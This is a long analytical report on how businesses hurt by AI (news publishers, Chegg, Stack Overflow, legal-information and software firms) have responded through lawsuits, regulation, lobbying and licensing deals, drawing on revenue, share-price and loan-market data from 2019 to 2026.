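Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google let publishers opt out of AI answers as part of the remedy. He declined in September 2025, although Digiday quotes him as agreeing that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place". In March 2026 he dismissed a case by small newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi, ruling that they lacked standing to sue and had not plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news (Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit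 Over AI Tools* (2026)). One of the owners said they might appeal, according to the Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now*.

### The British opt-out

Publishers have done better with regulators. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose rules on companies with entrenched market power without proving that they broke the law. It put Google's search business in this category in October 2025 and issued rules on how Google must treat publishers on June 3, 2026.

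Under CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must:

- let publishers keep their articles out of AI answers, and out of the training and fine-tuning (later adjustment) of its models
- let them do this for single pages as well as whole sections of a site
- not lower or alter their ordinary search results if they opt out
- tell them how users engage with their articles in AI answers
- cite its sources clearly, with links

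Google has nine months to comply. It had announced in March that it was working on an opt-out, and it told the CMA that controls for single pages were feasible but would take the full nine months (PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights*).

The rules do not require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the opt-out to give publishers more bargaining power, and says it may take further action to secure a "fair exchange of value". The British Copyright Council describes the rules as "tender steps in the right direction".

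Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out will restore lost traffic. If one newspaper withdraws its report of a court case, Google can write the same answer from another newspaper's report, and readers still won't click. A newspaper that opts out loses little traffic, because links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of clicks in the experiment, but it also gains little. The answers would get noticeably worse only if many publishers withdrew together. This is Olson's free-rider problem, and competition law may make it risky for publishers to agree to withdraw together, as it did for travel agents. The failed American bill would have removed that risk in the United States.

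A publisher with exclusive stories is in a stronger position, because Google can't find them elsewhere until competitors repeat them.

### The European complaints

A group of independent publishers complained to the European Commission in 2025, and that December the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. The Commission has since asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out is useful to them, with replies due by August 28, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

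Google introduced AI Overviews in France on July 22, 2026, more than a year after it began introducing them elsewhere in the EU. The earlier French fines may have contributed to the delay. By late October, five French publishers' associations had filed a complaint with evidence from the launch. Fines could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

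The Commission has not yet ruled on AI answers. In July 2026 it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, but that decision did not cover AI Overviews (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). The fine was 0.13% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so a penalty near the 10% limit seems unlikely.

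### Why politicians listen to publishers

US newspapers earned about $21 billion from advertising and circulation in 2022. Search advertising alone brought in $102.9 billion in the United States in 2024, according to the industry figure that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use. Yet Australia, Canada and the EU have all passed laws to make Google pay news publishers, while much larger industries have never had such a law.

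Publishers have some of the advantages on Callander's list. One is location, since many districts still have a local newspaper. Another is their message that democracy needs reporters, which is better than the message most failing firms have. Publishers also decide how to cover the politicians they lobby.

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman found evidence that owners' interests affect coverage. They studied newspaper reports on the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which allowed companies to own more television stations. Papers whose owners stood to gain mentioned the harmful effects of the change much less often than papers whose owners did not.

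A publisher used this influence more directly in an earlier case. In 1969 the Nixon administration opposed a bill to let competing newspapers fix prices and combine their business operations. The journalist Ben Bagdikian reported that Richard Berlin, the head of Hearst, wrote to Nixon on behalf of publishers and reminded him of their support. The administration then backed the bill, and Nixon signed it in 1970.

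A politician can see the risk of annoying the main newspaper in her district without getting a letter about it. This pressure should be strongest where a few companies own most of the press, as in Australia, and weaker in the United States, where many Republicans expect hostile coverage anyway. It has limits even in Britain. In February 2025 most national newspapers ran the same front page against the government's copyright plans, but Parliament still rejected the disclosure rule they wanted.

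### Licensing deals and the split among publishers

Since 2023, AI companies have offered the largest publishers money directly. News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, valued at up to $250 million over five years. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, but in 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 to $25 million a year. That is about 1% of the Times's revenue, which helps but is too little to replace the revenue it gets from readers.

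Google has been slower to pay. It is now expanding a scheme that pays publishers according to how much value their articles add to its AI products (Davies and Guaglione, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, 2026). About 100 publishers are in a pilot, of which one earned more than $1 million in a year and another about $50,000 to $60,000 (Slashdot, *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results*, 2026). Participants find the payments hard to predict (Abu-Fadel, *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, 2026). The News/Media Alliance, the main US trade association, represents over 2,000 publishers, so most have been left out.

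AI companies have good reasons to license articles from large publishers first. These publishers have famous names, big archives and enough lawyers to sue, and one contract covers hundreds of thousands of articles. A weekly paper in Arkansas may be the only source of news about its county, but few people ask a chatbot about that county. Small publishers therefore receive the least licensing money, even though they have lost the most search traffic.

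This gives large and small publishers different aims. A publisher with a good contract wants courts to punish AI companies that don't pay, and may fear that a rate set by law would be lower than its own. A small publisher needs a law that either pays every publisher by a formula, as Canada's fund does, or lets publishers bargain together. Neither has much to gain from frontier safety rules. A large publisher also reports on the AI companies that pay it, so Gilens and Hertzman's findings are a reason to watch whether its coverage of AI regulation changes.

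The split may not last, because contracts expire. When Meta refused to renew its Australian deals in 2024, News Corp again asked the government to use the bargaining code against Meta.

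## Chegg and other question-and-answer businesses

Chegg, the homework-help company that also sued Google over AI answers, is much closer to a clear case of collapse caused by AI than any news publisher. It had lawyers, lobbyists and several hundred million dollars when its students began to leave, but it doesn't appear to have asked any government to restrain chatbots.

### What Chegg sold

Chegg began by renting out textbooks, but its main product became Chegg Study, a subscription that cost up to $19.95 a month. In early 2021 subscribers could search 46 million answers to textbook and exam questions. Those who couldn't find an answer could submit their question, and one of more than 70,000 freelance experts in India would answer it, sometimes within 15 minutes, according to Sherwood News' *ChatGPT scrambled the Chegg*.

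ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could attempt any question in seconds, and its basic version was free. Early versions made many mistakes in mathematics and science, so some students still had a reason to pay for answers from experts. The experts' advantage shrank as the models improved.

Chegg's customers could also leave quickly because they paid by the month, and many would have left within a few years anyway when they graduated. Chegg therefore constantly needed new students, many of whom found it through Google.

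### Revenue, staff and market value

According to its annual results, Chegg grew quickly until 2021, stayed flat for a year, and then shrank faster each year. Every subscriber figure except the last counts everyone who paid at any time during the year.

| Year | Revenue | Change on the year | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $411 million | +28% | 3.9 million |
| 2020 | $644 million | +57% | 6.6 million |
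| 2021 | $776 million | +20% | 7.8 million |
| 2022 | $767 million | −1% | 8.2 million |
| 2023 | $716 million | −7% | 7.7 million |
| 2024 | $618 million | −14% | 6.6 million |
| 2025 | $377 million | −39% | 2.6 million in the second quarter, down 40% on the year |

Chegg cut about 4% of its staff in June 2023, then 441 jobs in June 2024, 319 that November, 248 in May 2025 and 388 in October 2025. It had 595 employees left at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator.

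Chegg's market value fell from about $14.7 billion in February 2021 to $191 million in November 2024. But it had already lost roughly three-quarters of its peak value, falling to around $3.5 billion, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only the later fall of about 95% in two years fits the definition of a sudden collapse. By February 2026 the New York Stock Exchange had warned Chegg that it might remove the shares from trading. Chegg said it might respond by merging its shares into fewer, more expensive ones, which suggests that they were trading below the exchange's minimum of $1. At less than $1 a share, the whole company was worth less than $112 million.

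Chegg was still operating in November 2026. In the third quarter its revenue was $46.5 million, down 40% from a year earlier, and it lost $4.7 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). It had $43.6 million in cash and investments and no convertible notes, the bonds that had worried its investors in 2024. Unlike Getty Images, Chegg has lost most of its customers but has so far avoided bankruptcy.

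### What caused the decline

The end of the pandemic boom explains most of the early fall in Chegg's market value. Its sales had soared when universities moved their teaching online. In November 2021 it warned that fewer students were enrolling, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. But the end of the boom can't explain why revenue has since fallen to less than half its 2019 rate.

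Chatbots began to draw customers away in 2023. That May, Chegg said ChatGPT was reducing its number of new customers, and its shares again lost almost half their value in a day. Dan Rosensweig, its chief executive, told an audience that summer that he had become a "poster child" for disruption by AI (Lutz, 2025, *Chegg's CEO once said he's the 'poster child' for AI shock*). Google launched AI Overviews a year later, so they can't have caused these first losses.

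Revenue fell much faster after AI Overviews spread. By Chegg's account, traffic from non-subscribers was down 8% year over year in the second quarter of 2024 and 49% in January 2025. Nathan Schultz, who had succeeded Rosensweig, said Chegg would not have needed to consider options such as a sale if Google hadn't launched the overviews (eWeek's *Chegg Files Seminal Antitrust Lawsuit About Google's AI Overviews Feature*). He said this while announcing a lawsuit against Google, so he had a reason to stress Google's role.

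The overviews probably account for only some of the 49%. Going by Agarwal and Sen's experiment, even an overview on every homework search would have cut clicks by only 38%, if those searches are typical. ChatGPT was also spreading in those months. In a survey by the investment bank Needham, cited by Sherwood News, the share of college students planning to use ChatGPT rose from 43% in spring 2024 to 62% that autumn, while the share planning to use Chegg fell from 38% to 30%.

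Chegg's reputation as a cheating aid may well have helped its sales at first. *Forbes* interviewed 52 students for a 2021 article, and 42 admitted using Chegg to cheat. But a student who only wants something to hand in has little reason to keep paying when a free chatbot will do. Shareholders sued Chegg for allegedly misleading them about how much its pandemic growth depended on cheating, and in 2024 the company agreed to settle for $55 million.

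### How Chegg tried to adapt

Chegg first tried to work with its new competitor. In April 2023, weeks before its warning about ChatGPT, it announced CheggMate, a study assistant that would run on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. That August, it turned to Scale AI, a company that helps developers train AI models, to build its own. Chegg hoped that its library of answers would make its assistant more reliable than a general chatbot. Sherwood News doubted that the library's 46 million answers could make up for OpenAI's several-year lead. Chegg now combines its own models with the most capable ones from other companies.

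In February 2025 Chegg sued Google and began to consider selling itself or leaving the stock market. That October it decided to stay independent, and Rosensweig returned as chief executive.

Rosensweig plans to use the remaining income from homework help to build a business selling language lessons and job skills training, mainly to employers. Chegg (2026) forecast in February that this business would grow by at least 10% over the year, but its third-quarter revenue was $16.4 million, 6% lower than a year earlier. In September 2026, Chegg also launched Internships.com, a careers site for students, which three colleges are trying out.

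### The lawsuit against Google

Chegg accused Google of reciprocal dealing, as Penske Media later did. It also made two other claims, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued Over AI Overviews For Hurting Traffic & Revenue* quotes from its announcement:

- monopoly maintenance: Google used its search monopoly and other unfair methods to push out companies like Chegg
- unjust enrichment: Google profited from Chegg's content without paying for it

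Like the travel agents, Chegg presented its case as a defence of the public. It warned that Google would leave a "hollowed-out information ecosystem of little use and unworthy of trust", according to Claims Journal's *Google’s AI Previews Erode The Internet, Edtech Company Says in Lawsuit* (2025). Chegg's shares lost a third of their value after it sued (Morris, 2025, *Online education company Chegg sues Google*), though it had also published poor results that day.

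Google was easier for Chegg to sue than OpenAI, even though ChatGPT had hurt Chegg first. Chegg could build on Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling against Google's search monopoly, while offering students a free chatbot doesn't break competition law. A copyright case would have been awkward for Chegg because it answered many questions from other companies' textbooks, and the publisher Pearson had sued it over this in 2021.

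Mehta dismissed Chegg's case along with Penske Media's in September 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, 2026). He described the exchange of free content for visitors as "simply how a general search engine works" (Rao, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, 2026). Chegg had already amended its complaint but could still appeal.

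An appeal would take a long time, and Chegg is shrinking quickly. Its quarterly revenue fell 62%, from $121 million in the quarter when it sued to $46 million in the quarter when it lost the case.

### Chegg's lobbying record

Chegg reported spending $810,000 on its own federal lobbying in 2023 and $800,000 in 2024, and ended its registration in the last quarter of 2024, according to filings collected by Legilist. The 2024 figure is almost five times the median for firms that lobbied in Kerr and colleagues' older study, but only 0.13% of Chegg's revenue that year.

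Chegg also hired outside lobbyists. The bills listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Chegg, Inc* cover job training, economic competition with China, and defence. They all date from 2021 and 2022, so they reflect what Chegg wanted before ChatGPT existed. Job training is now close to Chegg's main business. There is no sign that the company ever had its lobbyists work against AI companies, although Kerr and colleagues' findings suggest it could have done so quickly.

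Chegg made no political contributions in the five years to 2023 and belonged to two trade associations, TechNet and techUK, according to its own disclosure, reproduced in *Chegg Inc*. Neither association was a likely ally. TechNet opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. It lobbied for Chegg in Washington but also represented Google, a member that Chegg was about to sue.

### Stack Overflow

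Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, has lost an even larger share of its activity. Users posted about 108,000 questions in November 2022, about 25,000 in December 2024 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. AI did not cause all of the decline. The number of questions had been falling since the mid-2010s, partly because the site already had answers to the common ones and its moderators closed many new ones as duplicates.

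Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

The company has done much better than the website. It cut 28% of its staff in October 2023, but press reports in early 2026 put its revenue at about $115 million a year, with smaller losses than in 2023. Much of its income comes from companies that pay for a private version of the site for their staff. It also licenses its archive to AI developers, and signed deals with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI that May. It has not published the prices.

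Stack Overflow's legal claim to the archive is weak, since its users own their answers and publish them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. AI developers therefore pay mainly for fast and reliable access. When some users tried to delete their answers in protest at the OpenAI deal, Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended the users' accounts.

This income may not last, because an archive with few new questions contains little about new programming tools. But while it lasts, Stack Overflow has no obvious reason to want rules that slow down AI developers, who are now its customers. It doesn't appear to have campaigned for any.

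### Tutoring and language lessons

Companies that sell a tutor's time seem to have lost less than Chegg, at least at first. Nerdy, which owns the online tutoring service Varsity Tutors, had revenue of $190 million in 2024, 2% less than the year before. Parents may pay tutors partly to keep a child working, and chatbots are worse at that than at answering questions. But chatbots have improved a lot since 2024, so this may no longer be true.

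Some tutoring companies also sell to governments. Tutor.com sells to libraries, colleges and the US military, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by TUTOR.COM* lists seven people who have lobbied for it. A company like this can gain more from a larger education budget than from a limit on chatbots.

Duolingo, a language-learning app, is still growing even though chatbots can translate and hold conversations. Its revenue rose 13.7% year over year to $309 million in the third quarter of 2026, and its daily users rose 29% to 64.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Revenue growth has slowed from about 41% a year earlier, possibly because of AI, but people who want to practise a language every day can't get the same result by copying an answer.

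### Why Chegg did not campaign against AI

Chegg was already paying the fixed cost of lobbying in 2023 and 2024, so that cost can't explain its silence. It also had plenty of money, with more than $500 million in cash and investments at the end of 2023, even after spending over $100 million that year buying back shares.

Cost is a better explanation for the period since then. Lobbying at the old rate of $200,000 a quarter would use a fifth of the roughly $1 million Chegg expects to earn, before interest, tax and some other costs, in the last quarter of 2026. This fits Brainard and Verdier's model, except that Chegg apparently never lobbied for protection from AI.

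Chegg had money but very little of Callander's other three sources of power. Only 184 of its remaining employees work in the United States, and most of the people who wrote its answers were in India and could not vote in American elections. Its offices were in Silicon Valley, where AI companies employ far more people.

Chegg's message was even worse. Teachers worried about AI cheating might have been allies, but many had spent years trying to stop students from using Chegg. Britain and Australia have made it an offence to sell cheating services to students, and Chegg's annual report lists both laws among those that could affect its business. In September 2025, Chegg agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it made subscriptions hard to cancel.

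It is also hard to think of a rule that would have helped Chegg. A ban on using AI for homework would have covered its own assistant, and a rule that made AI models more expensive would have raised its costs. Stack Overflow had a similar problem. It was popular with programmers and had no reputation for cheating, but it stayed quiet too, which suggests that Chegg's reputation was not the only obstacle. In these two cases, the companies' silence is better explained by the lack of a useful rule to ask for, and in Chegg's case the lack of sympathetic voters, than by the cost of lobbying.

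Chegg's managers may also have hoped for too long that AI would help them. For two years after ChatGPT appeared, they told investors that AI would make Chegg's products better and cheaper to run, and it would have been hard to tell Congress at the same time that AI was destroying the company. Chegg ended its lobbying registration only weeks before February 2025, when it sued Google and blamed AI Overviews for its troubles.

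## Software and professional information firms in 2026

Chegg's shares fell because its customers were leaving. In February 2026, investors sold shares in much larger companies whose customers were still paying, expecting them to lose some of those customers to AI later. Most of these companies rent out software by subscription. Others, such as Thomson Reuters and RELX, sell legal, tax and scientific information to professionals, along with software for using it. They had the money, lobbyists and early warning to mount a serious campaign against AI, but most of them bought AI models and built products on them instead.

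### The February sell-off

On January 12, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself, working with the files on a user's computer. On January 30, it released 11 free plugins that adapt Cowork to particular office jobs, such as sales, marketing and finance. The legal plugin reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

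The largest falls came the following Tuesday, February 3. The Thomson Reuters figure below is from *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, and the others are from The Star's *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

| Company | What it mainly sells | Fall in share price on February 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Legal documents for consumers and small businesses | 19.7% |
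| Thomson Reuters | Legal and tax information, including the Westlaw database | 16% |
| RELX | Scientific and legal information, including LexisNexis | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal, tax and medical information | About 13% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

The selling spread to video game and advertising stocks, according to Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026). Fintool reported that the advertising group WPP lost 12%.

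On February 20 Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, which finds vulnerabilities in software and drafts patches for a person to review. Shares in security software companies fell, with CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each losing about 8%. Three days later IBM's shares fell about 13% after Anthropic described how Claude could modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use on IBM mainframes. By then the S&P Software & Services Index had fallen 25% since the launch of Cowork.

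### Why reports of the losses differ

Reports put the fall in Thomson Reuters' share price between 8.3% and 22%, mostly because they measured it at different times. Sharecast News (2026) gave 8.3% before the US market opened. Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders* gave both 14.2% and "more than 11 percent", and ComplexDiscovery's *Market Reaction or Overreaction?* (2026) gave 18% at the lowest point. The 16% in the table is probably the fall at the close. The 22%, from Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026), covers five days. The shares fell almost 6% more on February 5, when the company published its results (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Thomson Reuters shares plunge as it defends AI strategy*).

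Sources disagree about what the most quoted figure, a loss of $285 billion, refers to. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* applies it to the whole software index on February 3, while Goodman applies it to legal technology companies over five trading days. Goodman's version can't be right, because if these companies lost about 20% of their value, a $285 billion loss would mean they had been worth about $1.4 trillion, several times their actual value.

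The decline also began before the plugins. A large fund of software shares fell 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Axios reported in *The AI disruption in software is here* that the fund fell more than 14% over six trading days, a period that overlaps with the end of January. Not all of January's fall was about AI replacing software. Microsoft lost about 10% on January 29 after its quarterly results, partly because investors worried about how much it was spending on AI.

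The Star reports that RELX's shares had almost halved since February 2025, so they must have lost roughly 40% of their value before the plugins appeared. The plugins may have convinced some investors of something that others already believed.

### Collapse or repricing

This was a repricing, and Thomson Reuters kept growing even though it was one of the companies hit hardest. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1.83 billion, up 10% from a year earlier, with revenue from legal professionals up 9%. Recurring revenue, which is mostly subscriptions, also rose 9% and made up 88% of the total. The company didn't give a renewal rate, but this growth would be hard to achieve if many customers had left. If a tenth had left without being replaced, the rest would have had to pay 21% more for recurring revenue to grow 9%.

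Thomson Reuters' operating profit fell 22%, mainly because the company had made a large one-off gain a year earlier from selling a stake in another business. trend's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026) reports that the company raised its forecast for annual growth from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9%. But the new forecast excludes the print business, in which the company had just sold a majority stake. Because print had been shrinking, excluding it is enough to raise the growth rate. The company did not change its revenue forecast for its three main divisions.

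A share price depends on profits many years ahead, so good results now don't prove the investors wrong. A common formula values a company at next year's cash profit divided by the difference between the return investors want and profit's growth rate. Take a hypothetical company that will earn $100 million next year and whose investors want a 10% return. If they expect profit to grow 7% a year forever, the company is worth $3.3 billion. If they expect 5%, it is worth $2 billion, or 40% less, even if it hasn't lost any customers.

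Michael Kennedy of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that the fall probably reflected doubts about future growth more than doubts about survival. Subscriptions also delay evidence of lost customers, since a law firm that decided in February to drop a database may have to pay for it until its contract ends.

### The case that investors overreacted

The plugins were modest. Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies described the legal one as a set of prompts that could be used with any language model. Artificial Lawyer argued that the plugins were not very easy to use and that investors were selling off the whole sector, since LegalZoom's shares also fell despite its very different business.

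The plugin also threatened only part of what the legal publishers sell. According to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, it was a greater danger to Thomson Reuters' tools for automating legal work than to its database. Court judgments are public, but the notes, classifications and citation checks that the company adds to them took decades to build. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* predicts that companies relying on private data, regulatory compliance or a network of users will keep their customers. It argues that AI weakens other barriers to switching, such as the effort of learning a new program, because an agent can operate unfamiliar software for its user.

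Security software is the best evidence so far for the argument that investors overreacted. The Information's *How Thoma Bravo Found a Discount in a Hot Cybersecurity Market* reports that eight months after security shares fell, the sector was a bright spot for deals because buyers expected AI to increase demand for security software.

Axios pointed out that investors once thought mobile phones would ruin Microsoft, whose shares have since risen 789% in a decade. This is weaker evidence, because Microsoft is one of the companies that survived.

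Investors still had reasons to worry. Much business software costs a fixed amount per user, so a client that cuts its staff from 1,000 to 800 may pay 20% less for the same software. Some clients have also replaced software entirely. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, dropped a program for managing its web pages and built its own, saving tens of thousands of dollars, though most companies don't have as many expert programmers as Cursor does.

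By late November, shares in Salesforce, Adobe, ServiceNow, HubSpot and Intuit had fallen 25% to 60% since the start of the year, but a fund of software shares had fallen only about 10% (中财网's *AI重创软件股 650亿债务墙2028逼近* (2026)). Investors seem to have become more selective, which suggests the February selling was partly indiscriminate.

### The debt behind the software

Lenders have been slower to regain confidence in software companies. Private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, bought many of them between 2020 and 2022, when interest rates were very low. They often used seven-year loans with most of the principal due at the end. Most such loans have floating rates, so interest payments rise when central banks raise rates.

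Leveraged loans are loans to companies with large debts and weak credit ratings. Investors trade them, and a loan that trades below 80 cents per dollar owed counts as distressed. In October 2026, $131 billion of US leveraged loans were below that price, the most since May 2020, according to PitchBook data in *Stress in the system* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). That was 8.3% of all US leveraged loans, up from 3.4% a year earlier.

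JPMorgan put the amount of distressed loans at $139.8 billion (李, in *美国严重不良贷款规模已升至2020年以来最高水平*). The small difference between the two figures probably comes from which loans each firm tracks. JPMorgan found that technology companies owed 39% of the total, while PitchBook put software alone at 32%. Three software companies, CDK Global, Qlik and Quest Software, were the largest distressed borrowers in JPMorgan's data.

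Many of these loans will soon need replacing. Colliander (2026) reports in *Riskkapitalets skuldmur* that companies owned by private equity have $140 billion in low-rated loans due in 2028 and another $160 billion due in 2029. Around $60 billion fell due in a typical two-year period between 2023 and 2025. Colliander attributes about $100 billion of the $300 billion to software companies, while EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026) puts the software figure at $65 billion. The sources probably define software differently. About $45 billion of the $65 billion is rated B- or lower, well below investment grade.

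### AI or interest rates

Borrowing costs can roughly separate the two causes. A loan's yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying it at its current price. According to EconoTimes, software loans yielded around 9% early in 2026 and over 13% in November. The gap between software and the whole leveraged-loan market grew from about one percentage point to more than three, which implies that the market's yield rose from about 8% to about 10%. About half of the four-point rise for software was therefore specific to software, and the rest affected the whole market.

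PitchBook's figures support this. Software made up 12% of the loan index but 32% of distressed loans, which implies that about 22% of software loans were distressed, compared with about 6% of other loans. That 6% was still well above the 3.4% of all loans that were distressed a year earlier, so something besides AI was hurting borrowers.

The software-specific part isn't all due to AI either. Private equity firms own 84% of the stressed software companies, and these usually carry more debt than listed ones, so the same rise in interest rates hurts them more. Many buyers also overpaid. Tony Yoseloff, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner, blames software, interest rates and excessive valuations, according to 金融界's *AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力! 多家对冲基金警告* (2026).

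Several of these figures and warnings come from people with money at stake. The investment firm Apollo, whose economist publicized the rise in yields, called it a "double whammy" of AI and high rates in *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse*. Apollo is a large lender and benefits when borrowers have to pay more. Some hedge funds buy distressed loans and want lower prices, while private equity owners want lenders to stay calm. The market prices are harder to dismiss than the explanations because investors have traded at them.

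### Few software defaults so far

Actual defaults are more common in other industries. In the third quarter of 2026, defaults on private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks, rose from 0.8% to 1.5% of the amount lent, according to the investment bank Houlihan Lokey. Healthcare companies had the highest rate, followed by consumer companies (Noto, 2026, *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*). About 98% of the increase came from companies that broke a condition of their loan, such as a limit on debt, rather than missing a payment. The healthcare companies were generally not shrinking but had borrowed too much to buy other companies, as Getty Images and Wiser Solutions had.

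Software companies have avoided default partly by persuading lenders to wait. The security companies Sophos and Proofpoint both extended their loans in 2026, according to *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026). New loans are harder to get. Software's share of private buyout lending, by value, fell from 22% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, and borrowers that did well usually had low debts, paid high interest rates or could explain why AI would help them. One such borrower sells software that helps banks comply with financial rules. Regulation that obliges customers to keep buying a specialized product can therefore protect a software company from AI without restricting AI.

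The private equity firm Thoma Bravo nevertheless lost more than $5 billion on Medallia, which runs online customer surveys (Singh and McNeely (2026), in *Software Buyout King Orlando Bravo Attempts an AI-Era Reboot*). Medallia had heavy debts as well as exposure to AI. Deals for other companies continued, and in September Thoma Bravo was selling a $1.5 billion stake in Imprivata, a healthcare security company (DiMauro (2026), in *Thoma Bravo finds the SaaSpocalypse hasn’t killed off all the deals*).

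A private equity firm that owns dozens of software companies resembles the large member of a group in Olson's theory, which gains enough from lobbying to pay for it on everyone's behalf. Thoma Bravo could afford a campaign to slow AI down. But Singh and McNeely describe its founder as trying to prepare his companies for AI, and a campaign against AI might also frighten the lenders those companies need.

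### Partnerships with AI companies

At an event on February 24, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from DocuSign, FactSet, Intuit, LegalZoom, Salesforce and others. Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, spoke on a customer panel, and Anthropic showed how his company had used Anthropic's tools to rebuild CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. LexisNexis added Anthropic's legal plugin to its own assistant the same day. Thomson Reuters' shares rose 11% and RELX's 5.5%, according to Goodman. These gains recovered only part of the earlier losses, since a share that has fallen 16% must rise 19% to return to its previous price.

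Through the partnerships, the publisher gets a capable model without training one, and the AI company gets access to customers who won't trust a chatbot that invents court cases. But the AI company could later offer the whole service itself. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi wrote that many legal AI companies had assumed model makers would remain neutral suppliers, and that the plugin showed Anthropic going directly to those companies' customers.

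Thomson Reuters buys AI companies' models, competes with their legal tools and is developing a model of its own. It also sells them news to train on, and trend attributes the 12% growth in Reuters' third-quarter revenue to these licences. That growth amounted to $25 million, about 1.4% of the whole company's revenue. Licensing therefore gives Thomson Reuters some reason to want AI companies to prosper, but much less than its own AI products do.

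### Limits on data access

A software company can sometimes hold back an AI rival without help from a legislature. An AI agent that answers questions about a company's sales needs to read that company's sales records, which are often stored in Salesforce's or SAP's systems. The customer owns the records, but the software company controls the connections other programs use to read them.

In May 2025 Salesforce changed the rules for Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. This hurt companies such as Glean, whose AI tool searches a client's messages and documents. In March Celonis, which analyses how companies operate, had sued SAP, alleging that SAP used fees and technical barriers to stop customers from sharing their own data with its competitors.

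These limits give companies some of the protection a law would, and each company can set its own without waiting for the rest of the industry, so there is no free-rider problem. They also take effect in weeks, while the Motor Carrier Act took nine years. But customers may object, and a company that blocks every agent may lose clients to one that doesn't. That may be why Salesforce restricted bulk copying of Slack messages but agreed to connect its products to Cowork.

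The law could also take this power away. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor and take their data with them. For Salesforce or SAP, a rule on data access may matter more than any law about AI models. AI developers want open access to customers' data, so they and the software firms could well become opponents on this issue.

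### Lawsuits

The professional information companies have sued much less than the music labels. Thomson Reuters has a well-known case, but it dates from 2020 and was against a start-up, Ross Intelligence, that had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a search tool for lawyers. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence, partly because the tool competed directly with Westlaw. Ross, which had already closed and blamed the cost of the case, appealed.

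Thomson Reuters hasn't brought a similar case against Anthropic or OpenAI, which supply its models. Such a case would also be harder to win, because those companies could argue that their models do many things besides legal research. The Ross ruling still helps Thomson Reuters in negotiations, because it shows what might happen to a company that copies its database without paying.

Another kind of lawsuit concerns AI agents that act for a customer. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Perplexity argued that an agent should have the same access as the person it acts for. If courts agree, software companies will find it harder to keep agents out, while a win for Amazon would let those companies charge for access.

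### What their trade associations want

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, has had both Salesforce and OpenAI as members, so it is unlikely to campaign against AI models. It supports a national law that would require companies to assess AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring, and wants that law to override state laws. It also argues that copyright law should let AI companies train on material they have obtained legally, which is closer to what AI companies want than to what information publishers want.

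RELX can pursue that disagreement through the Association of American Publishers, to which its scientific publishing business, Elsevier, belongs. The association argues that AI companies should get permission before they train on copyrighted work. A large company can support AI through one association and seek to charge AI companies for using its content through another. Neither association has made frontier safety rules its priority.

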